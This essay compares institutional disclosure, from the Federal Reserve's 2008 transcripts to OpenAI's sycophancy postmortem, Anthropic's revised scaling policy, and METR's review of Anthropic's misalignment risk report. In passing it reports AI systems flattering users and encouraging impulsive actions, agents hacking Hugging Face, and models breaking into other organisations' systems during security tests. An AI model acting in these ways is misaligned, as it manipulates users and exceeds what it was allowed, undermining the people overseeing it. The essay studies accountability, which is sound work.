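On February 21, 2014, the Federal Reserve released the transcripts of its 2008 meetings. They covered eight scheduled meetings and six emergency sessions (Free Government Information, 2014) and ran to 1,865 pages, according to Bruegel's *Blogs review*, a roundup of economists' reactions. In September 2008, the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers had turned long-running trouble in the mortgage market into a worldwide crisis.

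Some of the remarks look mistaken in hindsight. At the Federal Reserve's August 2008 meeting, James Bullard, president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, said that systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure would bring down healthy ones, had "fallen dramatically". *Weekend Reading* (Calculated Risk, 2014) quotes him urging the committee to put less emphasis on it. Lehman filed for bankruptcy about six weeks later. When the committee met the next day, its chair, Ben Bernanke, arrived late and mentioned growing concern about the insurance company AIG. The committee left interest rates unchanged. *Transcripts detail Fed’s struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that officials hadn't yet grasped the scope of the crisis.

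In its statement that day, the Fed had already said it was worried about both weak growth and high inflation. The transcripts showed that members talked a great deal about inflation and unstable markets but seldom mentioned unemployment, according to CNNMoney's *Federal Reserve underestimated the crisis* (2014), though it adds that the data didn't yet point to the job losses that followed. Bruegel cites the economist Paul Krugman, who thought the committee had been obsessed with inflation.

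Readers also learned how little officials knew. In June 2008, three months after the near-collapse of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, a supervisor from the New York Fed told the committee that the Fed still had no hard numbers on the run that had brought the bank down. Announcing this at the time might have frightened other banks' lenders. By 2014 it was harmless to publish and could help readers understand why the Fed had reacted slowly.

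The transcripts were less help with the most disputed decision of the year, how to handle Lehman Brothers. Matthews (2014), in *Fed transcripts*, read them as showing that Bernanke chose to let Lehman fail, whereas Bernanke has long maintained that the Fed had no legal way to save it. But the FOMC held no meeting or call between August 5 and September 16, and officials dealt with Lehman in other conversations, so the transcripts contain only what members said about it afterwards. An AI company that published full transcripts of its safety committee's meetings could leave a similar gap if its chief executive made an important decision by telephone instead.

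The transcripts came out too late to help correct any decision from 2008 or to inform several later ones. The Senate gave Bernanke a second term in January 2010, and Congress rewrote much of American financial regulation that July. In January 2014 the Senate confirmed his successor, Janet Yellen, who had attended the 2008 meetings as president of the San Francisco Reserve Bank. About six weeks after that vote, the public got the record of what she had said at those meetings. With a one-year lag, senators could have read all the 2008 transcripts before any of these votes.

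Journalists and economists used the release most. *The New York Times*, in a summary that Free Government Information reproduced, concluded that a poor understanding of the crisis and an ingrained tendency to worry about inflation had held the Fed back at first, but that it later acted decisively. Future central bankers may learn from seeing how capable people misread a crisis, but it is hard to point to anything the Fed has done differently because of the release.

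### OpenAI's account of a flattering model

OpenAI published its best-known account of a bad decision within days of making it. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

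In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short and described some remedies. The software developer Simon Willison called this "relatively thin". On May 2 OpenAI published a much fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which delighted Willison (2025). He compared it to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

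OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to reward agreeable answers. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these doubts alone but decided to launch it, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

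This account comes close to a decision record. It gives the evidence, an objection, the option OpenAI rejected and why OpenAI rejected it. Someone who had seen only the release and the withdrawal might reasonably have assumed that nobody noticed a problem beforehand. But the account omits who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, whether any of them recommended waiting, and whether a launch date influenced the choice.

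It also leaves some uncertainty about how good the warning was. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody flagged it explicitly during this round of testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Once everyone knew the model was sycophantic, a remark that it felt off may have sounded more like a warning than it had in April. A disagreement log written before the launch would have recorded what testers said at the time.

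Outsiders could use OpenAI's explanation. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared the company's public statements with its actions for an audience that included policymakers and enforcement agencies. OpenAI had already withdrawn the model in response to users' reactions and its own monitoring, so the disclosure did not cause the withdrawal.

But OpenAI did make promises that outsiders could check. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, and it promised to add one. It also promised to consider blocking a launch over a model's personality, even if the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a number. Its system card for GPT-5, published that August, included results for sycophancy, though after such an embarrassment OpenAI might well have run the tests even without the promise. The second promise is harder to check, since outsiders would need to know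 when a tester had objected to a launch that went ahead.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to stop or slow down if it couldn't make its next models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, explaining that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, less careful companies might end up in front. It added that some protections against the most capable models would need cooperation across the industry or help from governments. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every company should do, and relies more on public risk reports and outside review.

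Holden Karnofsky, who had stopped writing in detail about every grant at Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, defended Anthropic's new policy at length in public. Some critics answered that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. Anthropic had conceded, in arguing for the change, that society can't leave these choices to the companies, and other critics complained that this deserved more than one sentence two-thirds of the way through. Defenders replied that the new policy acted on that concession, because published risks and independent reviewers would help build support for regulation. The critics objected that Anthropic could still release a model after a reviewer had told it the model was too dangerous.

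The argument continued in October, when Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, published a list of nine things that made him doubt what Anthropic stood for. They included the rewritten policy and a second, weaker framework that places no binding limits on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Dario Amodei's long reply. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays among the leading companies. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three other items on the list better, including a letter to Congress that the company had later walked back.

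Anyone could have found the change by comparing the old and new policies, but Anthropic's reasons gave critics something more specific to dispute, namely whether a pause by one company would achieve anything. This is a benefit, and few companies' chief executives would answer a critic so fully. But the public heard only the case that Anthropic's leaders settled on, and still doesn't know who inside the company argued for keeping the promise, whether anyone proposed a narrower version of it, or how much weight the leaders gave to revenue. The criticism also didn't lead Anthropic to restore the commitment.

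In the October dispute, Calvin was criticising Anthropic's response to the leak of a bill it had drafted for Congress. Outsiders therefore learned some of the company's political strategy from a document it hadn't chosen to publish.

### A public report and its private version

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is an unusually direct test because METR could compare what the public read with what the company wrote for itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, before Anthropic gave METR's embedded team its access, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and its comments led to only minor changes.

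In the public version, the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that hidden misalignment running through everything a model does was very unlikely. But it considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment. Readers could learn far more from this than from an announcement that the company considered its models safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

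So a member of the public could have reached the right conclusion for partly the wrong reason. The reason matters because models will become more capable. Someone who thought the monitoring was strong might expect the risk to stay low as that happens, while someone who thought the models were just too weak to do much harm would start to worry.

The same review is evidence for a less burdensome remedy than publishing everything. Readers now know whether the missing examples are favorable or unfavorable, though they still can't judge for themselves how bad the examples were. Much the same is true of METR's heavily redacted November assessment.

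Outside review has also led to some corrections. After criticising the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match changes discussed in a second, updated review. This is a modest result, since Anthropic would be changing an argument about its models, not a decision to build or release one.

### Who can act on what they read

When Sam Altman testified to a US Senate committee on May 16, 2023, senators and witnesses who agreed on little else all liked the idea of transparency. The political scientist Elizabeth Meehan was sceptical. Her response, *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* (2023), points out that governments like disclosure laws partly because they can leave the public and the market to punish bad behaviour. The public often can't do this, because people may not know what information they need or have the background to understand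 it, and companies can bury an important detail in a long document that few people finish.

Meehan wants a funded agency that enforces disclosure, has independent researchers conduct audits, and can fine both companies and their leaders. She would ask people what they want to know before deciding what companies must publish. She also warns that disclosure rules may protect large companies from competition, because they can absorb the cost of reporting more easily than small ones. California's law partly addresses this concern by placing its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

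In the California report that preceded that law, Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. They think transparency can make companies more accountable, but they recommend combining it with independent checks on companies' claims, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harm after release. On this view, publishing a deliberation helps mainly if somebody can compare it with other evidence and has some power over the company.

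Several groups have at least a little power to hold a company to account. Under New York's RAISE Act, a company could face a penalty if its decision record showed that it had broken its own safety framework. Investors can refuse to buy shares, or sue if what a company told them conflicts with its records. The documents in *Musk v. Altman* helped Elon Musk get his case to trial, although he had to sue to obtain them. Employees may be best placed to notice when a published account leaves out an objection, because some of them were at the meeting.

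Engineers at rival companies can act on what a company discloses without any legal power. Cotra often talks to researchers who read other companies' system cards and risk reports to see how those companies handle practical safety problems. These researchers are the readers most able to use a disclosure to make a product safer, but she says the documents rarely contain enough detail to be as useful to them as they could be.

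Legislators have mostly used disclosures to ask questions. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to the British minister for AI about the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She could raise these questions because the incident was public, and Liam Byrne could ask for METR's unredacted assessment because METR had told readers how much was missing. But when White refused on Anthropic's behalf, the published redaction notice gave Byrne no way to make the company comply.

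Outsiders can sometimes act on disclosures, but so far disclosure has worked slowly and indirectly. It would do more where a law already sets a standard and a reader only needs evidence that a company failed to meet it. Few such standards apply to AI companies' decisions about releasing models, so a reader who disagrees with a company's reasons can usually do little except say so.

### Which episodes companies explain

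OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to explain, but they had little chance of keeping either event quiet. Hundreds of millions of people could use the flattering model, and anyone could read the new policy. A company can much more easily stay silent about a warning it overruled without visible harm, or a model only its staff use.

Publishing records of only some decisions can make a company look worse than it is as well as better. Suppose testers raise doubts before ten launches, the company overrules them each time, and one launch goes badly. If the company explains only that launch, readers see testers who were right and executives who ignored them. Records of the other nine would show that launches usually went well despite similar doubts. A company that publicised only the releases it had delayed would look better than it is. Either way, outsiders couldn't tell how good the company's judgment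 normally is.

Researchers could count how often members disagreed with Alan Greenspan only because the Fed releases the transcripts of every FOMC meeting in a year, not just the interesting ones. No AI company has published anything comparable, so critics and defenders of these companies both argue from a handful of episodes.

Regular reports give a company less choice about when to disclose information. Anthropic's August risk report also included episodes the company might have preferred to leave out. A heading in Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, refers to unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents that had access to sensitive resources. Such admissions make the report more credible, but a reader can't tell whether Anthropic omitted something worse. METR's October reviewers could check the public version only against the internal one, so they too depended on what Anthropic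 chose to write down.

A company can also leave out an episode because it doesn't know about it. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, staff gathering records to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.
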